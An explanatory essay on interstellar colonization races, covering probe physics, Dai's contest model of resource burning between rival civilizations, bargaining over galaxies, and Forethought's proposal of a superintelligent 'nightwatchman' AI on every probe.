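In a comment on the talk, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that competition with Locusts would burn much of the universe's resources in expectation. He put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about Locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the value of the future. That estimate follows if Locusts take nearly everything when attack is easy and nearly nothing when defence is. But defence dominance protects only the galaxies that a civilization has already reached. A Locust could still reach the next galaxy first, and defence dominance would then let it keep what it finds there. The 20% covers only losses to conquest, so losses from the race to unclaimed galaxies would add to it.

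Greenblatt named two other dangers that he considered comparable to Locusts. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. If agents can trigger it, an agent with very few resources could ruin everyone's plans. The other is that a race to launch probes could favour civilizations that spend less time thinking about what they are doing.

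### Other advantages of wanting the wrong thing

Carlsmith also lists that last danger among the ways good values might be a handicap. Shulman suggests sending instructions after the probes have launched, which would give a reflective civilization some of the time it needs. But the civilization still could not take back a launch that turned out to be a mistake.

Moral constraints are a harder problem. A civilization that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has to refuse during the race, while its rivals do these things. The problem also arises during the race if the most competitive way to run a colony involves exploitation or suffering. A paperclip maximizer could adopt such methods without setting back its goal, but a civilization that wanted happy lives would have to count the victims against whatever it gained.

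Some good values also require protecting vulnerable beings. Carlsmith mentions biological humans, who need protection that a rival without humans wouldn't have to provide. He distinguishes the labour that gets something done, the values that direct it and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the children don't need to be as tough as the guard. Distance may therefore reduce the disadvantage, since Eudaimonian probes could be as tough and single-minded as any Locust while the people they work for stay at home, although someone would still have to defend the home.

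Finally, a civilization that doesn't care whether its descendants share its values can save the resources others use to prevent value drift. If Shulman is right about error correction, the saving is tiny. It would be larger if keeping a mind's goals stable took constant supervision.

Carlsmith admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to choose the rival. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had an edge over one's own, and a rival with bad values could have moral constraints or dependants too. He takes some comfort from this, since a civilization may never meet the rival it should fear most. But he also thinks competition pushes values toward those of the Locusts, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may do slightly better than one that wants it as a means. Shulman's argument suggests that this push would be weak among colonists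 who can wait, and that they would gain little by becoming Locusts themselves.

It is also uncertain how bad a universe full of Locusts would be. Carlsmith came to regret the name, which suggests mindless pests. A successful Locust would have to build excellent spaceships and solve new problems, so it would probably be extremely intelligent. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, the Locusts would be too. Carlsmith is more doubtful that their world would contain pleasure and beauty, and he thinks the chance that it would be very bad is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

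Carlsmith's remedy is to prevent Locust-like agents from being created, or at least from becoming powerful, which might mean limiting space colonization, population growth and weapons. He finds this frightening too, since a government strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian or end all growth and discovery. The limits would also work only against Locusts that arise within our own civilization. When an audience member asked about aliens, Carlsmith agreed that a civilization that had restrained itself would lose to fully developed Locusts from elsewhere, or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. He guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

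## Two groups racing from one star

Burning a galaxy to travel faster helps colonists only if the energy adds enough speed to matter. The simplest case is a race between two groups that leave the same star with the same technology and final goal, so if one ends up with more galaxies, its goal can't be the reason.

### What it costs to reach every galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what humanity would need to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into mirrors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers more mining, so the job takes only 31 years. Electromagnetic guns then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for slowing down. The payload is a 30-gram self-copying machine. Nobody knows how to build one, and the weight estimate rests mostly on a comparison with nature, where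 a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that produces more acorns.

| Braking engine | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Launch time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The launch times assume that the project uses the Sun's whole output and that a sixth of that energy goes into the probes. The six hours in the title is the longest of the three launch times. Antimatter probes go faster than fusion probes but need less energy in total, because they carry little braking fuel. With a payload of 500 tonnes, the largest that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, or about a millionth of the Sun's life.

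On arrival, each probe builds mirrors and launches more probes at the stars of its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes could settle nearly everything, which is too few for Hanson's selection for speed to have much effect.

Two estimates, neither of which includes a rival, suggest that launching the probes would take only a small share of an advanced civilization's energy. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay whose author cautions that they are not a physicist, assumes probes of about 50 tonnes, most of it shielding. It also assumes that so many would fail that each galaxy would need 100 to 1,000 of them. Trillions of launches at 0.9*c* would take about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that a probe travelling at 0.1*c* would need about 10¹⁵ joules, which a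 civilization using energy on the scale of a whole planet would use in a tenth of a second.

### What extra speed buys

In *Space races*, Sandberg asks how fast a group can go if it spends everything it has. Suppose it has resources of mass *R*, makes a fraction *f* into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy, which no known engine can do. The energy available is (1 − *f*)*Rc*². Accelerating the probes to a gamma factor of γ takes (γ − 1)*fRc*². Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/*f*, and therefore

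*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²).

A group that makes half its mass into probes can send them at 0.87*c*. If it makes a tenth into probes, they can travel at 0.995*c*, and if it makes a hundredth, at 0.99995*c*. Going from a tenth to a hundredth raises the speed by half a percent but leaves a tenth as many probes.

The time gained shrinks just as quickly. Over *L* light-years, a very fast probe arrives about *L*/(2γ²) years after light that left at the same time. For the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, the delay is 12,500 years at a gamma factor of 10 and 125 years at 100.

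These diminishing returns end the race for speed only when random delays are much larger than the lead a group could still gain by going faster. Until then, more speed is worthwhile because whoever arrives even a year earlier gets the site. If arrival dates vary by about a thousand years, as in the race between the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, there is little point in exceeding a gamma factor of about 35 on the way to Andromeda, or about 2,200 over 10 billion light-years if we ignore the expansion of space.

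That expansion gives colonists another reason to want speed, because it slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* says that 0.99*c* is enough to reach 97% of the reachable volume, but this assumes that the probe maintains its speed. On the distances that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated, a probe that coasts after launching at 0.99*c* can reach only about two thirds of the reachable volume. Stopping to build and launch a successor restores the lost speed. For a probe launched at 0.5*c*, doing this every billion years extends the distance covered by 86% and multiplies the volume within reach by more than six. Sandberg notes that this takes few resources, since each stop has to launch only one probe, or enough spares to be sure that one arrives.

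### Braking, dust and heat

Braking is the most demanding part of a fast voyage. In *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, Bailer-Jones (2026) explains that a rocket that has to stop as well as start needs the square of the mass ratio, so 100 kilograms of rocket per kilogram delivered becomes 10,000. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the squaring by using the guns for launch, but the mass needed to stop still grows exponentially. To stop a 30-gram payload from 0.5*c*, a fusion rocket must begin braking with a mass of 20 kg. From 0.8*c* it needs nearly 14 tonnes, and from 0.99*c* more than a billion tonnes. A fission rocket stopping from 0.99*c* would need more mass than Jupiter, while the antimatter rocket needs 3.2 kg.

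A group's top speed depends far more on its engines than on its resources. If antimatter rockets worked perfectly, a probe with a launch mass of 6 kg could bring a 30-gram payload to a stop from a gamma factor of 100. On Armstrong and Sandberg's other assumptions, sending 40 such probes to every reachable galaxy would take two or three days of the Sun's energy output.

Magnetic sails, which brake by pushing against charged gas, would save fuel. But Bailer-Jones expects them to be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and to weigh tonnes, so they would suit heavy craft but be useless on tiny ones.

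Dust also limits a probe's speed. Sandberg requires that a collision release less energy than it would take to break every chemical bond in the probe. If the probe has to survive a 2.5-microgram grain, this limits a bare 30-gram payload to about 0.13*c* and a 5 kg probe to about 0.91*c*. Most grains are millions of times lighter, so the danger comes from large grains, which are rare, though nobody knows exactly how rare. A group can build heavier probes or send more of them. Bailer-Jones cites simulations in which a centimetre of graphite or quartz stops all but the largest grains at 0.05 to 0.1*c*, but no one has tested this experimentally, even at those speeds.

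Sandberg calculates that at a gamma factor of 2, interstellar gas heats the front of the craft with 46 kilowatts per square metre. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a gamma factor of 12, and a long thin probe with a front of one square centimetre would reach it only at 96. *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (2026) is much more pessimistic, finding 116 kilowatts per square metre at 0.99*c* and concluding that no known passive material would survive. That seems too strong if heat is the only concern, because a surface that radiates 116 kilowatts per square metre settles at about 1,200 kelvin, some 600 below the melting point of iron.

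Fast protons also break bonds and set off showers of particles inside the probe, and this damage may well limit its speed more than melting does. The problem is worst inside galaxies. Greber and Blatter (2018), in *Intergalactic spaceflight*, put the density of the gas between galaxies at about one atom per cubic metre, a million times lower than that of the gas between stars.

### The richer group takes everything

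In the simplest version of the race, according to Sandberg, the group with more resources wins every target. It sends probes of the same mass to the same places as its rival and uses the surplus to make them faster. Suppose two groups hold 51% and 49% of a solar system and launch fleets of equal mass. By the formula above, each fleet's gamma factor is proportional to its owner's resources. If the poorer group's fleet travels at 0.866*c*, the richer group's travels at 0.877*c* and reaches a star 10 light-years away 53 days earlier. It also reaches every other star first.

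This is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption and a physical example of Taylor's games in which a bare majority takes almost everything. The poorer group knows the best strategy and shares its rival's goal, but it has slightly too few resources for the strategy to work.

Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed site, because an owner about to lose it could destroy its resources first, leaving the invader worse off than before. He adds that an invader with goals other than resources might attack anyway.

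The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes. Suppose the richer group has 100 units of resources, the poorer has 50, and there are ten equally good targets. If the richer group spends 10 units on each target, the poorer can spend 12.5 on each of four and win them, taking 40% of the targets with a third of the total resources. But if the richer group anticipates this, it can spend 13 units on each of those four and still have 48 left for the other six, where it has no competition.

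The richer group may not even need to anticipate its rival's launch. With the 51% and 49% fleets, it could launch toward the nearby star up to 53 days after its rival, or toward Andromeda 36,000 years after, and still arrive first. The poorer group therefore has to hide where its probes are going, or mislead its rival about their speed, for a very long time.

Sandberg finds that a civilization with no rivals, trying to settle a whole region as early as possible, should instead divide its energy so that each probe's speed is proportional to the distance of its target. All the probes then arrive together. Even with the farthest probes going at almost the speed of light, the civilization could use 42% of the available mass for probes. (Sandberg gives 27%, which seems to leave out a factor of two in his own formula.) This would be a poor plan in a race, since a rival could easily beat the slow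 probes to the nearby stars.

Once both groups reach a speed that no probe can exceed, extra resources no longer make a probe arrive earlier. The group whose probe happens to survive or have the smoother flight wins the target. Each group can still improve its odds by sending more probes. If every probe has the same chance of being first, each group should expect a share of the targets proportional to its resources, so a group with 51% of the resources would win about 51% of the targets. Both groups now have a reason to devote more resources to launches, and Sandberg expects them to launch even probes that will quite likely fail. The group with more resources can force its rival into these risky launches while keeping the safer targets for itself.

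### Gathering resources nearby first

Sandberg gives an example in which the slower group arrives first. Two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. The first uses 80% of a solar system's resources to go there directly at 0.83*c* and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 0.55*c*, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. Instead, it spreads to nearby stars, pools their resources, then launches and arrives after 214 years.

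According to his formulas, the second group spends about 12 years gathering the resources within roughly 7 light-years, about five solar systems' worth. It then covers the 200 light-years in 202 years, at almost 0.99*c*. If it gathered for less than 7 years, it would be too slow to catch the first group, and after 40 years it could no longer catch up.

The example assumes that the second group can use each star's resources as soon as it arrives. Sandberg mentions an earlier estimate that gathering them would take about 40 years. With that delay, the second group would arrive after about 254 years and lose. The delay matters much less on longer routes. In a race over 2 million light-years, a group could spend centuries gathering resources and still win by a wide margin.

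The first group loses only because it makes what Sandberg calls "a major strategic mistake". It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them and then set out for the distant target. If both groups understand the race, both will gather resources first, and the richer one wins again.

A group that gathers resources across a region also needs to burn only a small part of the region to travel through it fast. At the density of stars in Sandberg's example, a sphere 200 light-years in radius holds about 134,000 systems, and the second group burns about five of them. A faster fleet needs resources roughly in proportion to its gamma factor, but the radius of the region it has to harvest grows only with the cube root of the resources needed. Going from a gamma factor of 2 to 100 million would need a radius only 464 times larger.

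### Waiting for better ships

While technology is improving, a ship that leaves later can arrive earlier. For a destination *L* light-years away, it is worth waiting *d* years to raise the speed from *v*₁ to *v*₂ (as fractions of the speed of light) if

*L*(1/*v*₁ − 1/*v*₂) > *d*.

Increasing the travel speed from 0.5*c* to 0.8*c* justifies a wait of up to 7.5 years for a star 10 light-years away and almost 1.9 million years for Andromeda. Over a billion light-years, an extra billionth of the speed of light saves a year.

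*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) states the difficulty in its most extreme form: every probe will be overtaken by a later one. For nearby stars this cannot go on for long. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, assumes that top speeds double every 15 years. Waiting a year then shortens the trip by a little under 5%, which saves more than a year only if the trip takes longer than about 22 years. If a ship can already reach a star in less time than that, waiting would only delay its arrival. Heller gets the doubling time by drawing a line between the speeds of a steam locomotive of 1804 and Voyager 1, launched in 1977, and does not claim that the trend will continue. If speeds doubled more slowly, the 22-year threshold would rise in proportion to the doubling time.

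Sandberg applies the waiting rule to rivals. A richer group has little reason to launch early unless it expects future improvements in speed to be worth less than its advantage in resources. If both groups reason this way, they wait until technology stops improving, and then the richer one wins everything. The poorer group therefore does better to leave early and in secret. With a head start of 20 years at 0.5*c*, it could claim everything within about 20 light-years of the star before a rival travelling at 0.99*c* caught up. The two groups have the same final goal but choose different launch dates because one is poorer.

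Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a dominant group that has no use for other galaxies but fears that dissidents will escape to them. The dissidents need only a few very fast probes, and by the time anyone works out which way they went, it may be too late to catch them. To be safe, the dominant group has to reach most of the universe first with its own probes, which they call "police probes". Its launch would look just like that of a civilization that wanted the galaxies for itself, although its probes might leave the galaxies untouched.

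### Whether most of the resources would burn

Sandberg concludes that fast settlement need not waste much, because a small region has enough resources to bring probes to their maximum useful speed. He allows two exceptions, both involving the number of probes, which has no natural limit.

The first is sending extra probes to make up for losses on the way. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance and the density of dangerous dust. Armstrong and Sandberg round 30.7 antimatter probes per galaxy up to 40. If there were ten times as much dust, the farthest galaxies would need 30.7¹⁰ probes each, or about 700 trillion. By their energy figures, the whole project would still take less than half of what the Sun will emit in its lifetime, but much more dust than that would make the energy needed prohibitive. Sandberg therefore expects that sending extra probes will usually either take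 few resources or be hopeless.

The second exception is sending additional probes to improve the odds of winning once both sides are at top speed. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. Final goals matter again here, since a Locust may keep sending probes that use more resources than they can be expected to win.

*Relativistic Colonization*, the post about craft that copy themselves in flight, comes to a much darker conclusion, that perhaps most reachable resources would end up as rocket fuel. A single launch of such craft can grow into a fleet that settles a whole galaxy at once. If an ordinary probe arrives 10,000 years before the fleet, its descendants can have spread at most 10,000 light-years by the time the fleet arrives. In a galaxy the size of the Milky Way, that covers about 4% of the disc, and the fleet takes the rest.

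A larger launch from home might achieve the same thing without copying probes in flight. Sandberg calculates that the mass-energy of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at a gamma factor of 3.7. Aiming them would be hard. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* points out that astronomers see a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as it was 10 billion years ago, while a probe would arrive about 11 billion years from now. The probes would have to travel toward the galaxy together and choose their stars as they got close.

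The post also expects crews to keep improving their ships on the way, for example by raising their speed from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*. A commenter objected that this takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little gain. The faster speed requires about three and a half times the kinetic energy but saves 9 million years over a billion light-years, so in a race it would be well worth it if the ships could get the fuel.

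Getting the fuel is the weak point. At one atom per cubic metre, a scoop of one square metre would collect about 16 grams in a billion light-years. To burn most of the gas in a region, craft would have to cover nearly the whole sky ahead of them with extremely light scoops. Their speed would also be limited. Greber and Blatter find that a ship which stops the matter it collects cannot exceed a gamma factor of 2, or 0.87*c*, even if it turns all of that matter into energy. At that speed, giving a particle the ship's speed takes as much energy as the particle's entire mass contains. A ship could go faster only if it let the matter pass through without stopping it.

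Engineers are sceptical about collecting fuel in flight even for short trips. The usual design, the ramjet, scoops up hydrogen and fuses it. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) reports a consensus that the basic version is probably not realistic for fast travel between stars. Even a perfectly efficient ramjet would need a scoop hundreds or thousands of kilometres in radius. *Equation of motion of an interstellar Bussard ramjet* (2007) reports that escaping heat and lost gas would lower its top speed.

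So the version without stops looks unlikely to outrun an ordinary probe at 0.99*c*. Rare stops for fuel, the author's fallback, would resemble Sandberg's and use few resources, unless the racers launch many probes from each stop to improve their chances of winning. Most of the disagreement therefore depends on how many probes a racer would launch from each stop.

The calculations from 2026 don't settle how much two racing groups would waste. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* find that launches use few resources for a civilization with no competitors. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes civilizations that use up all the resources of each galaxy before they move on, but it assumes this consumption rather than deriving it from the resources a race would require. Estimating the waste requires knowing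 how much each additional probe improves a group's odds when both groups already travel at top speed. Without that figure, writers in 2026 still disagreed about whether racers would use up a tiny or a large fraction of the resources they reach.

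## Two owners of one galaxy competing for the next

In an online exchange, Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about how much colonists would waste by racing each other. Dai had criticized how AI safety researchers use the strategy-stealing assumption. The proof behind it applies only to unit-sum games, and Dai thought colonization was closer to a tragedy of the commons, where everyone's effort to take more leaves less in total. Greenblatt answered that the game would be mostly unit-sum for people who care about resources in the long run, provided their AI systems reliably did what they wanted. Vacuum decay was one of the few exceptions Greenblatt allowed.

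Greenblatt reasoned that a tiny share of a civilization's resources can launch an enormous number of probes at almost top speed, so burning more gains nothing. Greenblatt held this view without much confidence and had not looked into it closely. Dai replied with a language model's argument that racers would have to turn nearly all the matter around them into propulsion because of the energy needed to go faster. Another participant objected that once probes reach a speed like 0.999*c* or 0.9999*c*, going faster brings no meaningful advantage.

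Dai accepted that the passage did not settle the question, and made the better argument that a side that cannot usefully go faster can still send more colony ships, and warships to escort them. Dai then used a small model to show how many resources two rivals might use up if extra effort always won extra territory.

### Dai's model

Two players each own half of Galaxy 1, and nobody owns Galaxy 2. Each player burns some amount *c* of what it owns in order to win a share of Galaxy 2, and the shares are proportional to the amounts burned. The first player ends up with

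*U*₁ = (0.5 − *c*₁) + *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂),

which is the part of Galaxy 1 it still has plus its share of Galaxy 2. Economists use the same formula, the Tullock contest, to study lobbying.

Burning a little more matter uses up exactly that much and wins territory at the rate *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² per unit burned. This rate falls as *c*₁ grows, so the player should keep burning until it drops to 1. The other player reasons the same way, so they burn equal amounts *c*, and the condition becomes 1/(4*c*) = 1. Each player therefore burns 0.25, half of what it has. They split Galaxy 2 evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to the even split at the start, each would have finished with a whole galaxy.

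More owners would make this worse. If *n* equal owners share Galaxy 1 and compete in the same way, together they burn (*n* − 1)/*n* of it, so ten owners burn 90%.

### Rivals who want different things

Dai's players both care only about how much matter they end up with, wherever it is. That describes the Eudaimonians, who want happy lives, but it describes a paperclip maximizer and a calculator of pi equally well. All three would burn the same 0.25 against each other. To see when goals make a difference, we can extend Dai's model by giving each player a weight *w* for how much it values matter kept in Galaxy 1 compared with matter won in Galaxy 2:

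*U*₁ = *w*₁(0.5 − *c*₁) + *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂).

A civilization's weight is how much it values what it keeps at home. The Eudaimonians have a weight of 1. Suppose another civilization, the Explorers, mostly wants to live in new places and values what it keeps half as much, so its weight is 0.5. Locusts want only to spread, so their weight is 0. If neither civilization runs out of matter to burn, the first burns *w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂)² and the second burns *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂)², where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. Locusts do run out, because they don't value what they keep and so burn their whole half.

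| The Eudaimonians' rival | Eudaimonians burn | Rival burns | Eudaimonians' share of Galaxy 2 | Eudaimonians end with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other Eudaimonians (*w* = 1) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.750 |
| Explorers (*w* = 0.5) | 0.222 | 0.444 | 33% | 0.611 |
| Locusts (*w* = 0) | 0.207 | 0.500 | 29% | 0.586 |

Every player in the table starts with half a galaxy and the same technology, but the Explorers burn twice as much as the Eudaimonians and win two thirds of Galaxy 2. The Eudaimonians burn slightly less against a more reckless rival, because each unit of effort then wins them less.

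The Eudaimonians could copy the rival instead. If they burned 0.444 against the Explorers, they would win half of Galaxy 2 but finish with 0.556 of a galaxy rather than 0.611. If they burned everything against the Locusts, they would finish with 0.5 rather than 0.586. Copying is therefore an equally effective strategy, as the strategy-stealing assumption requires, and it gets them an equal share of what remains, but they do better by accepting a smaller share of a larger total.

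Against the Eudaimonians, any player that puts a weight below about 0.41 on its home galaxy would burn everything, just as Locusts would. An astronomer watching such a player could not tell whether it cared nothing for its home galaxy or cared for it 40% as much as for the next one.

The difference can also disappear if Galaxy 2 is valuable enough. If winning it is worth two galaxies, because it leads to others, the Eudaimonians should also burn their entire half, and they and the Locusts split Galaxy 2 evenly. So in this model too, goals matter mainly toward the end of the race.

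### How much territory effort buys

These results depend on Dai's assumption that shares are proportional to effort at every level of effort. If burning more than a thousandth of a galaxy won no extra territory, each side would burn that thousandth, win half of Galaxy 2 and finish with 0.999 of a galaxy. Explorers would do the same as Eudaimonians. Locusts might burn more, but they would win no more territory. Only a civilization that valued its home matter more than 250 times as much as new territory would burn less.

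A thousandth of a galaxy is far more than enough for speed. In a galaxy like ours, that would be a hundred million stars or more, while Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that reaching billions of galaxies would take only a few hours of one star's output. Greenblatt seems right about this part of the argument.

The extra ships in Dai's model are harder to dismiss. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, sending one antimatter probe to each of 100 billion stars in the next galaxy would take less energy than the Sun puts out in an hour and a half. Sending a thousand to each star would take about two months of the Sun's output. But there is no obvious point to stop adding probes. In Dai's model, as in Sandberg's race between equally fast probes, a side's chance of winning a star is its share of the probes sent there, whether the total is ten or ten billion.

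Between these cases, each extra ship might help less than the last. This can be modeled by raising each side's effort to a power *r*, so that the first side's share is *c*₁^*r*/(*c*₁^*r* + *c*₂^*r*). Dai's model has *r* = 1. If *r* is 0.1, a side that burns twice as much as its rival wins only 52% of Galaxy 2. Two Eudaimonian civilizations would then burn 0.025 each, a tenth as much as before. The Explorers would still burn twice as much as the Eudaimonians, but would gain less than two percentage points by it. Locusts would burn all they had and get about 57%, leaving the Eudaimonians with 0.90 of a galaxy.

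Nobody has measured anything like *r* for colonization, and it could be close to 1 if the outcome depends on a battle between fleets that arrive together. But time also limits how much a racer can burn, as the participant who had criticized the language model's passage pointed out. Most of the matter in the reachable universe lies between the starting point and the farthest galaxies, and by the time settlers in the middle can harvest much energy, the frontier will be far past them.

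Dai thought this depended on assuming either that probes can fly directly to the farthest galaxies or that a star takes millions or billions of years to harvest. Suppose instead that probes can travel only about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, and that settlers can quickly turn a star's mass into energy, perhaps with small black holes. Colonies in the middle would then have plenty of unclaimed targets and could use a lot of energy to reach them.

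A rough calculation suggests that the harvest matters more than the range. If random delays shift arrival dates by about a thousand years, a racer has little to gain by staying home much longer than that to build a bigger fleet. A star like the Sun shines for some 10 billion years, so in a thousand years it emits about a ten-millionth of its light. Colonists who live on starlight therefore cannot use half a galaxy's energy in that time, whatever their goals. Even a Locust would have to launch with most of its fuel unspent or arrive too late. Colonists who can convert mass directly into energy have no such limit, and for them Dai's model might be about right.

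### Agreements not to race

Greenblatt's second reason for expecting little waste was that the parties would negotiate. Most of them would want to avoid burning galaxies, and Greenblatt did not expect many to have values like the Locusts'. Dai did not dispute that a deal might be easy, but objected that it might not give each side a share that matches its resources, since some parties can credibly threaten to destroy things, or to risk destroying them, and others can't. For example, in a game of Dai's about risky moves, nobody takes the risk, but the more cautious player still does worse.

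The extended model gives the same result. Suppose the Eudaimonians and the Explorers agree to burn nothing and bargain over Galaxy 2. The Eudaimonians gain from any deal that gives them more than 11% of it, because they save the matter they would have burned. The Explorers gain from any deal that leaves the Eudaimonians less than 56%. If they settle halfway between these limits, the Eudaimonians get one third and the Explorers two thirds, the same shares as in the race. The agreement saves two thirds of a galaxy from burning but leaves the shares as unequal as before.

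Because the Explorers and the Eudaimonians want different things, they can do better still by trading. The Explorers could give up their half of Galaxy 1 and take all of Galaxy 2. The Eudaimonians would then have a full galaxy instead of 0.83 of one, and the Explorers would also be better off, because they value the matter they give up half as much. Two civilizations with the same goal could not both gain from such a trade.

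Locusts want territory, so they should accept a pact against waste if it gives them more than the 71% of Galaxy 2 they win in the race. Carlsmith's argument that they would refuse a pact against waste is right only about one that stops the burning and changes nothing else. The Eudaimonians gain as long as the Locusts get less than 91%. If the two sides settled halfway, at 81%, the Eudaimonians would finish with 0.69 of a galaxy, which is more than the 0.59 they get by racing but much less than the whole galaxy they could have had with a neighbour like themselves. Locusts who enjoy burning for its own sake might ask for a little more territory, or burn their own half of the home galaxy.

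Terms like these reward any civilization that can convincingly pretend to be Locusts. A negotiator who knew the other side's goals could recognize the bluff, but civilizations may not be able to show one another what their goals are.

Both sides would also be strongly tempted to cheat. Suppose two Eudaimonian civilizations promise to burn only 0.01 galaxies each. If both keep the promise, each finishes with 0.99 galaxies. If one secretly burns 0.09 instead, it wins 90% of Galaxy 2 and finishes with 1.31, while the other finishes with 0.59. The less both sides have promised to burn, the more a small violation wins, and the victim may not find out until the cheat's probes have landed.

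### A guard on every probe

A court could punish the cheat on Earth, but the research group Forethought argues that punishment across millions of light-years would come too late or not at all. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a universe of independent colonies as "galactic anarchy". If one colony breaks the rules, its neighbours may take millions of years to learn of it, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than put resources into a campaign against the offender. Defence dominance makes punishment even harder, because it protects offenders too.

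Forethought therefore wants enforcement to travel with the colonists. The name comes from Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, with a short list of rules. In outline it would work like this:

- In the colony that the probe founds, the nightwatchman stays more powerful than anyone else. To do so, it may have to watch the growth of industry and the building of other advanced AI systems.
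- It lets no probe leave unless the probe carries another nightwatchman and obeys whatever limits on racing people have agreed.
- It stops colonists from seizing other people's property, from destroying the universe and from creating suffering on an astronomical scale. In all other matters they govern themselves.
- If colonists in different systems want a binding contract, it can monitor and enforce it. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as defence against aliens.
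- It accepts changes to the rules from a legitimate authority, for example after a vote.

The contracts matter for trades like the one between the Eudaimonians and the Explorers. Forethought gives the example of two traders, one on Earth and one in Andromeda, who each promise to run computations that the other values. The trader on Earth could keep its promise for 2 million years before learning that the other never did.

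The idea comes from a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that recommends how governments should handle the arrival of superintelligence. The supplement mentions a nightwatchman in passing, as a way to stop colonies from launching probes at resources that belong to others. Greenblatt is one of the scenario's six authors. Someone can doubt that racers would burn many resources and still want such a rule, since theft and sabotage would remain possible even if racing wasted nothing. Forethought is itself unsure how large the waste would be, and asks whether anyone could harvest a star's energy quickly enough to use most of it on probes.

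Limits on racing could backfire if any probe escaped the scheme. If the rules capped speed at 0.99*c*, a group that escaped at 0.999*c* would reach distant galaxies millions of years before everyone who obeyed. A cap on the share of each system used for launches would be safer, because a very small share is enough to reach almost the highest useful speed. The nightwatchman would hardly slow a probe down if Shulman is right that instructions weigh very little. The scheme also gives people less reason to escape than the complete ban on colonization that Hanson considered, because it lets them expand.

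Forethought asks for 100% reliability and concedes that nobody can achieve it today. With 10²² stars in reach, a failure rate of one in a trillion would leave 10 billion systems unguarded. That might be tolerable if racing were the only concern, since most of those systems would lie far behind the frontier with nothing unclaimed nearby, but even one failure would be too many if it allowed something that could destroy the universe.

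Forethought lists serious drawbacks to such rules. They might last as long as the colonies do, and nobody would want to be bound forever by the laws of any past government. Broad rules that are hard to change could end moral progress, while dishonest colonists could get around rules that are narrow or easy to change. Forethought proposes delaying the first launches until people have thought carefully about the rules and understand the technology they have to guard against. Ord's figures suggest that such a delay would be tolerable, as long as everybody waits.

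Identical nightwatchmen would also share their faults, so one bug could affect every settled system at once. Engineers could use several designs, but each additional design would raise the chance that at least one is faulty.

Another objection is the surveillance, which might have to cover every large industrial site in every system. Some people would value the future less for that reason alone. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once colonists had settled everything within reach, and ideally once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good. Most lives might come after that point. However, Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow rules.

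### Who would own the galaxies

A rule against taking other people's galaxies requires deciding who owns them. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a critical essay, describes the plan in the AI 2040 scenario and its supplement, under which people would receive claims to space resources and could sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

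Waiting a thousand years would put only about 3,000 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies out of reach. But if each wait were ten times as long as the last, the tenth release would come after 10 billion years, when a large part of the total would be out of reach. Somebody would have to settle those galaxies before then and hold them for owners not yet chosen.

The essay objects mainly to the sales. It expects rich buyers to end up with most of the claims, as happened when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, so it would rather make the claims impossible to sell. But a ban on sales would also prevent useful trades. Someone who wants a comfortable life has little use for a second galaxy, whereas someone who wants as many happy lives as possible can use a thousandth as well as the first. If they can trade, they avoid a race in which everyone burns resources and the galaxies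 go to whoever minds that least. The galaxies go instead to the people who need them most for their goals, or at least to those among them who can pay.

Property rights do not end the competition if people know in advance how the division will work. According to the essay, the supplement warns that people who expect the future to go to those with bargaining power will spend the crucial years of AI development competing for that power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. This would be the same kind of contest Dai describes, but fought on Earth with money and influence before the first probe leaves.

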